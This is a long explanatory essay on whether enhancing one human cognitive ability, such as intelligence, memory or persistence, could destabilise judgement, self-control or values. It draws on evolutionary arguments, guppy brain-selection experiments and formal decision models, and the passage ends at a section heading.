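# Balanced and unbalanced cognitive enhancement: does raising one mental ability destabilise judgement?

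## What balanced and unbalanced enhancement mean

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that improves a mental capacity beyond its normal healthy range or adds a new one. This definition follows *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) and does not require the change to be beneficial. By the same standard, sweat glands that produced more than the normal amount of sweat in the heat would count as enhanced, though few people would want them. Candidate methods for cognitive enhancement include stimulant drugs, weak electrical currents through the scalp, and genetic selection or editing. Enhancement is unbalanced when it raises one capacity but not those that guide it, check it or depend on it. It is balanced when the capacities that must work together keep pace with each other.

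Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence, illustrates the worry about imbalance with a three-year-old in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). If the child suddenly gained both the strength and the self-control of an adult, the immediate physical consequences would not be so bad, because the child could hold back. Benson-Tilsen calls the change "disastrous" if the child gains only the strength. He favours amplification, for reasons he gave in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), and lists the example among the objections to it. He has in mind gains on the order of 30 or 50 IQ points.

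The example of the stronger child raises a similar question about reasoning, memory and attention. Would a person who became much better at one of these become worse at judging, controlling impulses or keeping their values? The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because muscles play little part in self-control, so the child has as much of it as before. Reasoning, memory and attention do contribute to judgement and self-control, so raising them could improve those capacities, damage them or leave them unchanged.

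### The capacities, and how well tests capture them

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. Charles Spearman discovered these positive correlations in 1904, and general intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind them. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that g accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores when people of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests. Two different sets rank people in nearly the same order. The ranking also lasts, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80.

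Nobody knows what produces g. Most psychologists treat it as a real attribute that causes performance on the tests, but it could also be a consequence of that performance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out this distinction. If g only summarises many overlapping abilities, enhancement has no single target, and an intervention that raised the total score might improve some abilities and not others.

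Judgement means forming well-supported beliefs, knowing how far to trust them, and using them to choose well. One measurable part is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people say they are 70 per cent confident, they are right about seven times in ten. Another is myside bias, which is searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or wants. Researchers can look for it by showing people equally good evidence on both sides of a question they care about. Choosing well is much harder to measure because it depends on what the person was trying to achieve.

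Self-control means acting on one's considered aims despite an immediate impulse to do otherwise. One obstacle to it is present bias, the extra weight people give to costs and rewards that arrive now. Self-control is part of self-regulation, the wider ability to steer behaviour towards longer-term goals, and measures of self-regulation agree poorly. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 522 people 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires, most of them related to self-regulation. Scores on the tasks could not predict scores on the questionnaires, or the reverse, and the researchers concluded that self-regulation "lacks coherence as a construct". Marek, Heep and Hildebrandt (2025), in *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, looked for a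 general factor of self-regulation in data on nearly 12,000 American children and could not reliably establish one. Some of the disagreement is noise, because people often score differently on the same behavioural task on different days. Even so, experimenters have no counterpart to g that they could measure before and after an intervention.

Wisdom is sound judgement about ends and about one's own limits, as distinct from skill at solving set problems. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, link it to problems that no textbook method can solve. For instance, the values involved may have no common scale, the decision may change what the person wants, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better.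 This skill is hard to measure with a test that has an answer key, because it partly consists of noticing that one does not have the answer.

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom anyway, but Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, report that different measures seldom correlate above 0.30 with one another and that no outside criterion exists for deciding who is wise. Depending on the measure, wisdom rises with age, falls, does both in turn or does neither. Its link to intelligence looks weak. *How to measure wisdom* compares four measures on this point, and their correlations range from −0.15 to 0.22 with inductive reasoning and from 0.12 to 0.18 with vocabulary. Wisdom and intelligence may be nearly independent, or the wisdom scales may just be poor. It is hard to tell which, because the measures agree so little with one another.

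A person's values are the ends they care about and how they rank them. A questionnaire can record which values people endorse, but the answers can't be scored as right or wrong. *Wisdom and value orientations* found that the number of values associated with wisdom varied considerably depending on which measure of wisdom was used.

Some traits are easier to measure than others, which is a reason to expect unbalanced enhancement. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence broadly enough to include wisdom and good judgement, but concedes that in practice the word will refer to IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase. He accepts that raising only the easily measured traits could distort something.

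### Three meanings of balance

The plainest meaning of balanced enhancement is that all capacities grow in the same proportion. It is also the hardest to apply, because mental capacities have no common unit. IQ scores measure a person's standing relative to other people, so we can't tell from a 15-point gain, which is one standard deviation, how much more intelligence someone has. Nobody can say what twice as much wisdom would be. Equal growth also wouldn't guarantee a working result. An animal scaled up tenfold in every dimension would weigh a thousand times as much, but its bones would be only a hundred times as strong, so they might break under its weight.

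The three-year-old illustrates a different idea, that power should grow no faster than what restrains it. If the child has ten tantrums a week and adult strength makes each one twenty times as destructive, total damage stays level only if tantrums fall to one every two weeks. Restraint can safely grow faster than power, so a child who gained self-control but no strength would be no cause for worry, even though that growth would be very uneven.

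Balance can also mean that each part of the mind stays within the range in which the others can work with it. Strengthening any part too far is then dangerous, even restraint, since a person who inhibited every impulse would never act. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020) give a simple example in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*. Performance usually peaks at medium levels of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, so the same dose can help a person who starts low, do little for one in the middle and harm one who starts high. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that evolution fitted the parts of the brain to one another also depends on this meaning of balance.

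The same proposal can be balanced in one sense and unbalanced in another. A modest improvement in memory alone makes memory disproportionate to other abilities, but it may stay well within the range that the rest of the mind can handle. Imbalance can also be worth having. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be a net gain today even if it took some brain tissue away from the sense of smell.

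### Four ways imbalance could do harm

Improving one capacity may harm others by diverting a resource they need, just as someone who plays the piano every evening has no evenings left for friends. Colzato and colleagues apply this logic to the brain, arguing that because its capacity is limited and its networks compete, a gain in one function should produce a loss in another. Such a link is usually called a trade-off. If harm arises this way, losses should appear at the same time as the gain, grow with it, and affect functions that draw on the same resource.

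Trade-offs between mental functions are compatible with the positive correlations behind g, the tendency of people who are good at one mental task to be good at others. Rich families spend more than poor ones on both houses and cars, but each family still has to choose between the two. The argument is weaker where it assumes a fixed total of resources, because an improvement that let one function use fewer resources would free some for the others. Colzato and colleagues add that experimenters may miss a loss because they never tested the function that suffered. This is fair, but it also means that almost no result could count against the theory.

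Parts can also stop working well together even though none of them has got worse. New glasses are an everyday example. *Improving vision to prevent falls in frail older people* (2007) describes a randomised trial of 616 people in Sydney, whose average age was 81. One group received usual care, and the other had full eye examinations and treatment where needed, which for 92 people meant new glasses. Over the next year, 65 per cent of the treated group fell at least once, against 50 per cent of the usual-care group, and the treated group's rate of falls was 1.57 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 2.05).

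A likely mechanism involves the reflex that turns the eyes against each head movement to keep the view steady. According to *Subjective Verticality Is Disrupted by Astigmatic Visual Distortion in Older People*, large changes in glasses alter magnification and therefore how far the eyes must move, which could contribute to dizziness. If so, harm should increase with the size and suddenness of the change, then fade as the person adapts. The falls data fit the prediction about size. In *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment*, 74 per cent of people fell after a major change of prescription and 53 per cent after a minor one. But people were not randomly assigned to major or minor changes, and those who needed the biggest corrections may have been frailer to begin with. Chen, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Eye care practitioners and falls prevention for older adults*, mention another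 possible explanation, that people who saw better may have taken more risks. So even a randomised trial that finds clear harm can leave its cause uncertain.

Greater ability may instead amplify an existing flaw. A driver who follows too closely is more dangerous in a faster car, even though the habit is no worse. Similarly, a person with strong myside bias who gets better at constructing arguments may use the skill to defend what they already believe. This kind of harm should occur mainly in people who already had the flaw. It should also persist after they get used to the new ability, since there is no misfit to adapt to, and practice may make it worse.

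Finally, goals may shift without the person noticing. A doctor who turns out to be good at running a department spends more time on budgets, wins praise for it, and after ten years cares more about the budget than about the patients, without having decided to. Tests of ability would show no loss, and the doctor might report being content. If goals have shifted, the values recorded afterwards should differ from those recorded before the change, and old friends might notice the difference sooner than the person does. People also revise their values when they come to understand more, so calling the shift harmful requires some reason to think that the person would have rejected it had they seen it coming.

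### Harm and mere lack of benefit

To destabilise judgement, self-control or values is to make them worse than before. Arguments about enhancement often confuse this with failing to improve them. Research on eyesight and falls has an example of each. In the Sydney trial, the treated group fell more often than the untreated group. *Dynamic trajectories in visual function and fall risk in older adults* followed a representative sample of older Americans and found that those whose vision improved were not protected against falls. This is no sign that better vision hurt them.

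A low correlation between intelligence and wisdom belongs with the American result. If the two are independent, raising intelligence by 30 points should leave wisdom unchanged. Predicting disaster requires the further premise that the same amount of wisdom is no longer enough once a person can do more. That premise may well be true, and it is what makes the three-year-old frightening. But it concerns how much damage a lapse can do, which no test of self-control would detect, because the child's score would not have changed. Evidence of worse outcomes should therefore be kept separate from evidence of worse capacities.

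Small studies make it even harder to tell balanced from unbalanced enhancement. The Sydney trial recorded 31 fractures in the treated group and 18 in the other, a relative risk of 1.74 with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 3.11. That interval is compatible with both no effect and a threefold increase. A small study of enhancement that finds "no significant change" in judgement may be just as uninformative.

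### What a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups. One group would have a single capacity raised far beyond its normal range, another would receive a balanced improvement, and the third would receive no enhancement. Researchers would measure judgement, self-control and values beforehand and for years afterwards to see whether any harm faded, partly using observers who did not know which group each person was in. Testing several doses would help to show whether the harm came from diverting a resource away from other capacities or from a poor fit between the raised capacity and the rest.

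No one has run such a test, chiefly because no one can yet raise human intelligence that far. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one to study. With genetic methods, researchers would also have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, and randomly assigning children to an untested alteration of their minds would be very hard to justify. Even if these obstacles were overcome, researchers would still lack good measures of wisdom and self-control.

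Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, each of which supplies some part of the missing experiment.

| Kind of evidence | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary argument | Reasons why natural selection has not already raised a capacity | Proof that those reasons still apply |
| Formal models | Idealised agents that improve in one respect only | Assurance that people resemble the agents |
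| Philosophical argument | An account of what ability does without wisdom | Any measure of how often it happens |
| Experiments with drugs and brain stimulation | Random assignment and a real change within a person | Large or lasting gains |
| Case studies | Extreme differences in a single capacity | A comparison group |
| Development | Capacities that mature at different speeds | Separation from everything else that changes with age |
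| Tests on adults | Large samples and direct measures of bias | A change in anyone's ability |
| Genetics | Genetic correlations, the degree to which the same variants influence two traits | Data on people far outside today's range |
| Studies of AI | Sudden, large gains in ability | A human brain as the thing enhanced |

The experiments come closest in design, but *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* warns that their evidence of trade-offs comes from laboratory tasks that bear little resemblance to everyday life. Some of the other substitutes probably err in opposite directions. In people with naturally high intelligence, the rest of the mind had all of childhood to adjust, so comparing them with their peers may understate what a sudden gain would do. Patients who developed an unusual ability after a brain injury have also lost brain tissue, so their cases may overstate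 the effect.

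## Evolutionary arguments that improving one part disturbs the rest

Natural selection has shaped the human brain for hundreds of thousands of years, and clearer thinking must often have helped people survive and raise children. If a small change to the brain could make everyone much cleverer without any drawbacks, it should have spread long ago. No such change has spread, which suggests that small changes with this effect do have drawbacks. Some writers go further and argue that they would impair the rest of the mind.

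### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, stated this as a rule for people who hoped to raise intelligence by surgery or drugs: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes brilliant for a while after an operation. The argument is that the brain has reached a local optimum, where any small change would make it worse even though some larger set of changes might improve it. Human brains grew enormously in recent evolutionary time, and the simple mutations that could have raised intelligence further have probably all occurred in somebody. Any that raised it greatly but did not spread must have left their carriers with fewer descendants.

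The law applies only to simple changes. If an improvement needs fifty mutations that are each harmful alone, it may never have arisen, and we can infer nothing about its drawbacks from its absence.

Yudkowsky expected the harm to come mainly from diverted resources: "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less." Neurons that process sound cannot switch to vision a moment later. He also expected people to misuse the abilities they still had. When two abilities supply the same kind of answer, a person might ignore the weaker one even where it is the better guide. That habit would damage judgement even if the weaker ability had lost no neurons.

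Yudkowsky's evidence was thin, and his main example was himself. He described a gift for analysing causes alongside so little mental energy that he had stopped going to school. He had taken a test score at eleven as a sign that something rare had happened in his brain. He later called the statistics "totally worthless", because he had forgotten to allow for skipping a school year, but he kept the theory. He also meant it as practical advice, and thought a specialist with a few blind spots could still be happy and useful to humanity. He believed people could get round his law, though not "by accident", much as engineers work around Murphy's Law by planning for things to go wrong.

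By 2009 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. He argued that each part of the brain is adapted to an environment that consists of the other parts working as they do today. If one region starts sending much stronger signals, neighbouring regions receive input that they did not evolve to handle. Evolution has made the brain robust only against the kinds of disturbance that occurred over billions of past lives. His chief example was psychosis, which even a slight chemical imbalance may cause. He also mentioned Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that combines unusual sociability with severe difficulty in reasoning about shapes.

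On this view, one successful enhancement is poor evidence that a second will work. If each change has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the rest of the mind in order, the chance of getting through five changes is 59 per cent, and through ten, 35 per cent. Yudkowsky thought the odds would be worse than this, because each change would use up some of the brain's tolerance and make the next one riskier. Some kinds of madness might take years to appear, and a person whose goals shifted gradually might never notice.

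One reader objected that everybody's goals change over a lifetime and that most people are content with the result. Another replied that people who had lost their empathy would not miss it, which seems right but only shows that an unnoticed loss is possible. The argument about tolerance likewise gives a reason to expect faults but no estimate of how often they would occur, and the 90 per cent figure above is invented. The brain might also recover its tolerance if people waited between changes, since it can reorganise itself to some extent even after serious injury.

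### Too much persistence

Psychologists have put the idea of an optimum into numbers with a model that also describes foraging animals. A bird that has eaten most of the berries on one bush must decide when to fly to the next, and an office worker must decide when to drop one task for another. Let *F(t)* be the total payoff from staying with a goal for *t* seconds, and let *T* be the time it takes to switch. Each goal yields less and less as time goes on. If the next goal will be much like this one, the payoff per second is *F(t)/(t + T)*, and it is highest at the time *t\** that satisfies

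*F′(t\*) = F(t\*) / (t\* + T)*.

The left side is the rate of reward from the current goal at that moment. The right side is the average rate, including the time lost in switching. It is best to stay with the current goal while its rate is above the average, and to leave when it falls to the average.

If *F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t)* and switching takes 5 seconds, the best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds, when the person has collected 82 per cent of what the goal could ever yield. Doubling the person's persistence raises that share to 97 per cent but lowers the payoff per second from about 0.104 to 0.090, a loss of 14 per cent, because the extra gain is too small to make up for the delay in reaching the next goal.

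The result depends on where the person starts and how long it takes to switch, as a second column for a switching time of 20 seconds shows.

| Seconds spent on each goal | Payoff per second if switching takes 5 seconds | Payoff per second if switching takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| 2.9 | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| 5.8 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

When switching is quick, a drug that doubles persistence gives a 16 per cent gain to a distractible person who gives up after 1.45 seconds, but harms someone who already stops at the right time, after 2.9 seconds. Some stimulant trials have found roughly this pattern. If switching takes 20 seconds, however, the second person also gains, by about 4 per cent, so the best level of focus depends on the work someone has to do.

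The model treats persistence as a fixed habit, which makes the drug look worse than it might be. People able to concentrate for longer can still choose to stop. The danger is greater if the drug also weakens their sense of when to stop. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he considered increasing willpower by removing frustration. Frustration is unpleasant, but it also prompts people to try something else. He contrasted this with the behaviour of the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of its burrow while it checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again. In one account, it did so forty times. A person who never felt frustrated might have excellent self-control by most tests and still waste years on a hopeless project.

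### Trade-offs between abilities

Even when more of an ability is always better for the task at hand, increasing it may weaken a different ability. The psychologists who apply the foraging model to enhancement argue that the loss should then be larger than the gain. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and performance on each is the square root of what it receives. With 50 units each, both score 7.07. Moving 20 units from the second to the first raises the first score by 1.30 and lowers the second by 1.59. The loss is larger because of diminishing returns. This holds a trait at its optimum, because anyone who departs from the best division does worse overall.

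For small changes, though, the net loss is tiny. Moving 2 units instead of 20 gains 0.140 and loses 0.143, so a shift a tenth as large produces a net loss only about a hundredth as large. Even if evolution has balanced two abilities perfectly, then, a modest enhancement of one should do almost no net harm, and the serious losses should come with large enhancements. Experiments that produce only small gains could therefore miss the problem.

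The calculation also weights both abilities equally. Suppose someone cares twice as much about the first. Moving 20 units to it then gives that person a gain of 2.59 and a loss of 1.59. Evolution balanced the abilities according to how much each contributed to leaving descendants, but people today need not weight them the same way.

Trade-offs of this kind clearly exist in the body. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient. Mental examples are harder to interpret. High doses of caffeine often bring anxiety and spoil fine movements, but caffeine itself may cause these effects, rather than the increased alertness. Luria's patient Shereshevskii had an apparently limitless memory but struggled to recognise faces. People with a large working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, do better on many tests but often fail to notice their own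 name in a conversation they have been told to ignore. Missing the name is a loss if it came with a warning, but otherwise they have done what the experimenter asked.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Algernon's Law gives no method for finding its own exceptions. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers one, called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed enhancement would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer and look for places where the comparison fails, because a much worse engineer could hope to do better there. An updated version by Bostrom and colleagues groups the possible answers under three headings.

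Altered trade-offs arise because people no longer live as hunter-gatherers. In the table of persistence, for example, if modern work made switching goals take 20 seconds instead of 5, the best time to leave a goal would move from 2.9 seconds to about 4.6. A brain that had evolved for quick switching would then give up too soon. It may be possible to correct such a mismatch without being able to design a brain, just as someone who could never design a car can still fit it with tyres for icy roads.

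Evolutionary incapacity means that selection could not have produced a trait, or has not had time to. No animal could grow a silicon chip, for example. The appendix may illustrate a local optimum, because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, which would stop evolution from gradually shrinking it away. A surgeon can remove it in one step. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. If it raises fitness by 0.1 per cent and is present in one in ten thousand copies of the gene, it needs about 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

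The remaining answer is value discordance, a difference between what people want and what leaves the most descendants. Contraception is the obvious example. Evolution did not produce it because it reduces the number of descendants, so its absence from our biology is no reason to suspect a hidden defect.

A good answer removes one ground for suspicion but does not prove that the enhancement is safe. It is more worrying if nobody can think of an answer, because the enhancement then probably has a drawback that nobody has identified, and it might be serious or slow to appear. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, genetically engineered for better memory, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. People would want to know about such an effect before taking a memory drug, but a memory test would not reveal it.

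### A larger brain

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or 60 per cent in newborns. For most of human history, food was scarce and a baby with a bigger head was more likely to get stuck in the birth canal. Many people now have plenty of food and can have a caesarean birth, so Bostrom and colleagues conclude that an intervention that moderately increased brain growth before birth or in infancy would meet the challenge. This is limited reassurance, because nobody knows how much intelligence the extra tissue would add. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.4 with cognitive ability, and people with naturally larger brains may differ in other ways.

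Experiments on guppies test the drawbacks of a larger brain more directly. For *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred some lines of the fish for large brains relative to body size and others for small ones. To test learning, they placed cards with two or four symbols at the ends of a tank and put food beside one of the numbers. Later they showed the cards without food and watched which way each fish swam first. After two generations of selection, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but they also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

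The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the result was about learning, and suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish had no other food and all ate every day. A separate check on 24 fish found no significant difference in willingness to eat, though it could have missed a real difference with so few fish.

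The costs in this experiment match what the evolutionary argument predicts about fitness, but they fell on digestion and reproduction. Results from other tests of the guppies were mixed. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no link between brain size and how the fish learned when the rewarded choice kept reversing, although the lines had differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size two generations earlier. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, did link larger brains to a more "proactive" personality, which in animals usually means bolder and quicker to explore. The researchers had not selected for boldness, which can increase a fish's risk of being eaten but isn't the same as bad judgement.

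Breeding fish for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, comes closer to unbalanced enhancement. The telencephalon may do some of the work that the neocortex does in mammals. According to *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection* (2021), its size changed substantially over four generations while the other regions stayed the same size. If every part of the brain depended closely on the size of its neighbours, these fish should have been impaired. By the fifth generation the lines differed by about 10 per cent in telencephalon volume, and the fish with the larger ones did better on a test of working memory, finding hidden food in 60 per cent of trials against 49 per cent. In a test of self-control, where the fish had to swim around a clear barrier to reach food, both lines did about equally well overall, and those with the larger telencephalon improved more with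 practice. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found that the change did not disturb the way the fish move together in shoals.

*Executive functions and brain morphology*, however, found that in one cichlid species, fish with smaller telencephalons did better at the barrier task. Unlike the guppies, which differed because of selection, these fish differed naturally, so something else about them could explain the result.

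The guppies are good evidence against the idea that enlarging one part of a brain must upset the others, but they are less informative about a sudden change in an adult human. Each fish grew up with its enlarged telencephalon, so the rest of its brain could adjust during development. Any fish that the change harmed badly would also have been less likely to breed, so selection would have removed its defects from the line. The 10 per cent difference is also small, and swimming around a barrier is a very different task from deciding whom to trust.

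### A drug that reduces sleep

Sleep is a harder case because it has functions besides saving energy, and scientists do not fully understand them. If people evolved to sleep for eight hours only to save energy, a drug that let them sleep for four would benefit anyone with enough to eat. Bostrom and Sandberg treat stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil with more caution than extra brain growth, because nobody knows which evolutionary trade-offs shaped human sleep or whether those trade-offs have changed.

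A drug that increases alertness could plausibly damage judgement if it hides the need for sleep without meeting it, so it would help to know which it does. Removing the need itself would do no harm, but people who only stopped feeling tired would lose a warning and might go on making important decisions late at night with great confidence. Severe lack of sleep can even cause psychosis. A test of alertness would not detect the damage to judgement.

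### Calories, mutations and robustness

The most common reply to the evolutionary argument is that food is now abundant. This reply works well for brain size but less well in general. Some memory drugs work by raising the level of acetylcholine, a neurotransmitter that the brain could presumably have evolved to make more of. Making more may have taken too much energy, which abundant food would now supply. But people may instead benefit from forgetting most of what happens to them, and abundant food wouldn't change that.

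*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a forum post, calls the argument fairly weak and gives iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine has helped many people, but mainly by correcting a deficiency. Evolution cannot put iodine into soil that lacks it, and bringing someone up to the normal range is not enhancement in the sense used here. Coffee is a better example, but its benefits are modest, and Algernon's Law is about major improvements.

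A stronger objection is that a typical level of intelligence may not be an optimum at all. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, because selection removes them slowly and new ones keep arising. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, clever people may just have fewer of them, rather than one ability pushed past its proper balance. Replacing the harmful variants would then be more like repair than redesign, and it could still take people beyond today's normal range, since nobody is free of them.

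It remains uncertain whether new mutations do much to lower intelligence. If they do, the children of older fathers, who inherit more of them, should score lower on average. Some Swedish data showed no such effect. Alternatively, selection may hold intelligence near an intermediate level because further gains carry a penalty. Both explanations could be partly right, with some variants damaging the brain in general and others improving one ability while impairing another. An intervention could then be balanced or unbalanced depending on which variants it changed.

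Biologists can also point out that living things cope well with disturbance. Organs are modular enough for surgeons to transplant a kidney, even though we did not evolve to receive one. The philosopher Allen Buchanan accuses opponents of enhancement of imagining the organism as a "delicately balanced, harmonious whole", in remarks that The New Atlantis quotes to criticise his position. His objection has some merit, and the guppy evidence supports it. But the mind is less modular than the body, because judgement draws on memory, attention and emotion at once. Robustness can also limit enhancement, since a brain that counteracts disturbance may cancel a drug's benefit along with its harm. The most likely outcome is then that the drug fails to help, rather than that it destabilises the mind.

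Bostrom and colleagues deny that their challenge depends on the view of evolution that Buchanan attacks. They argue that if they overestimate how well evolution has tuned the body, their test will raise too many false alarms, while any enhancement that passes despite that bias will look safer. This is a fair defence of the enhancements that pass, but it also means that a failure may reflect our ignorance of evolution more than any real danger.

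### Scaling every part together

If the danger comes from changing parts relative to one another, one solution is to change them all equally, as the economist Robin Hanson suggested in response to Yudkowsky's 2009 argument. He thought that speeding up every part of the brain in the same proportion should work, and that adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion probably would too. One could then experiment with the relative sizes of the parts. Evolution had no way to make neurons run much faster and faced strict limits on their number, so their present speed and number don't suggest that higher values would be harmful. In the terms of the challenge, this is an answer from evolutionary incapacity. The proposal also doesn't need a common unit for mental capacities, because researchers can count neurons and time their firing.

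The main reply was that the brain has no single clock, so speeding up everything by the same factor would be difficult, and the outside world would not speed up with it. Suppose a brain learns to connect two events if they occur within one second of each other. If it ran ten times faster, that window would shrink to a tenth of a second, and a child who touched a stove and felt pain half a second later might not connect the two. People might adapt, but they would have to relearn some of what counts as cause and effect.

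To a person whose whole brain ran ten times faster, an hour-long meeting could also feel like ten hours, and a reward due next month could seem most of a year away. If their patience had not changed, they might become worse at waiting for the reward, even though the balance between the parts of their brain was the same. This is speculation, since nobody has run a human brain at that speed, but it illustrates how a brain whose parts remain in balance could still be poorly matched to the pace of the world around it.

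Adding neurons creates a separate problem because it changes either the number of connections per neuron or the fraction of the brain each neuron reaches. If the number of neurons doubles and each still connects to the same fraction of the others, the total number of connections quadruples. If each neuron keeps the same number of connections, it reaches only half as large a fraction of the brain. Hanson's idea may still be the safest route to a much more capable brain, but the speedup would probably require running the brain as software, and no biological method comes close to achieving it.

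### Fitness and judgement

The evolutionary argument supports only the conclusion that a simple change that greatly raised intelligence would probably have led people to leave fewer descendants under ancestral conditions. Poor judgement is one of many possible reasons. The change could also have made births more dangerous, used too many calories or delayed children, none of which would make anyone's judgement worse.

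Some fitness costs may be signs of better judgement. Yudkowsky argued that selection favoured self-deception, because people who sincerely believe their own excuses are more convincing, and that it favoured winning arguments whether or not one was right. If so, some of today's myside bias exists because it increased fitness, and an enhancement that removed it could lower fitness while making people wiser. But if part of human reasoning evolved to explain away flaws in one's own position, improving reasoning in general might strengthen that part too.

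What people value can also differ from what increases fitness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Such a change might have reduced their ancestors' fitness by leading them to spare enemies who later came back to fight, or to help people who never returned the favour. Anyone who thinks the world needs more compassion could regard those effects as part of the benefit. Conversely, sociopathy may have persisted in human populations because exploiting others is advantageous as long as few people do it. If that is right, natural selection can preserve a trait that is disastrous by a person's values.

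## Formal models in which better reasoning leads to worse decisions

Evolutionary arguments suggest that raising one ability may have a hidden drawback, but they rarely specify the drawback or when a person would suffer it. Researchers can work out both in a formal model by calculating them from explicit assumptions. Real people may not resemble the people in the model, so it can show how an improvement could do harm but not how often this happens.

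### Errors that cancel

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best, which concerns systems that would work perfectly if several conditions all held. If one condition can't be met, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. For example, a monopoly holds output down to keep prices up, while a firm that pays nothing for its pollution produces too much. Breaking up a polluting monopoly would fix the first problem but might increase pollution, because output would rise.

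The mathematics of the theory of second best does not depend on its economic interpretation, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to many other subjects. *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* (Besharov, 2004) applies it to the mind. Besharov imagines a friend who keeps overestimating his chances in exams and business ventures. Teaching him modesty may leave him worse off if he has other biases too.

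In Besharov's model, a person decides how hard to work today on a project that pays off later. The person overestimates what effort achieves, has a present bias and feels regret. Without the regret, the problem is simple enough to work by hand, and it takes a form that Laibson (2018) also uses. Let the true value of effort *e* be

*10e − e²/2*,

where *10e* is the later benefit and *e²/2* is the immediate cost. The best choice is *e* = 10, which is worth 50. Now suppose that present bias shrinks the later benefit to 0.7 of its true size in the person's eyes, while overconfidence inflates it by 1.4. Together they multiply it by 0.98, so the person chooses an effort of 9.8 and gets 49.98 out of a possible 50.

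| Errors that remain | Effort | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias and overconfidence | 9.8 | 49.98 |
| Present bias only | 7 | 45.5 |
| Overconfidence only | 14 | 42 |
| Half of each (0.85 and 1.2) | 10.2 | 49.98 |
| Neither | 10 | 50 |

Curing either error alone does harm, but halving both does none. This is the clearest formal case for balanced enhancement.

The harm depends on the sizes of the errors. If present bias multiplies the benefit by *b* and overconfidence multiplies it by *c*, the loss is *50(1 − bc)²*. With *b* at 0.7, correcting overconfidence does harm whenever *c* is between 1 and about 1.86. A person with *c* = 2 would gain from the correction, because their overconfidence far more than offsets their present bias. An underconfident person with *c* = 0.8 would also gain, because both of their errors reduce effort. Correcting one error therefore does harm only if the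 two errors work in opposite directions and the corrected one did not greatly overcompensate for the other.

Any pair of errors with *bc* = 1 produces exactly the right effort. Besharov notes that someone who could measure the biases but did not know the right decision would not see that the person was already making it. Correcting every known bias can also make decisions worse if others remain undiscovered. Besharov adds that if people who decide badly tend to drop out, those who remain may have biases that offset one another. This resembles the evolutionary argument, with competition in place of natural selection.

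It is less clear how often real biases cancel. Besharov cites a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which overconfidence makes up for weak willpower, and Matthew Rabin's suggestion that people who save too little may also overestimate how much they will need in retirement, but neither is a measurement. *Comparative Bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for listing biases without comparing their sizes, even though many topics have biases in both directions.

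Not knowing a person's other errors can be a reason to cure the one we know about. Suppose an overconfident person has a second error that is equally likely to multiply the perceived benefit by 0.7 or by 1.3. Without a cure for the overconfidence, the loss is 0.02 in the first case and 33.62 in the second, or 16.8 on average. With a cure, it is 4.5 in both. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that satisfying the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this and stresses that the effect of any one change depends on its context. For effort, we know part of the context. Present bias makes people do too little of the work that pays off later, so it would be wrong to treat the second error as equally likely to go either way.

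### Foresight about one's own weakness

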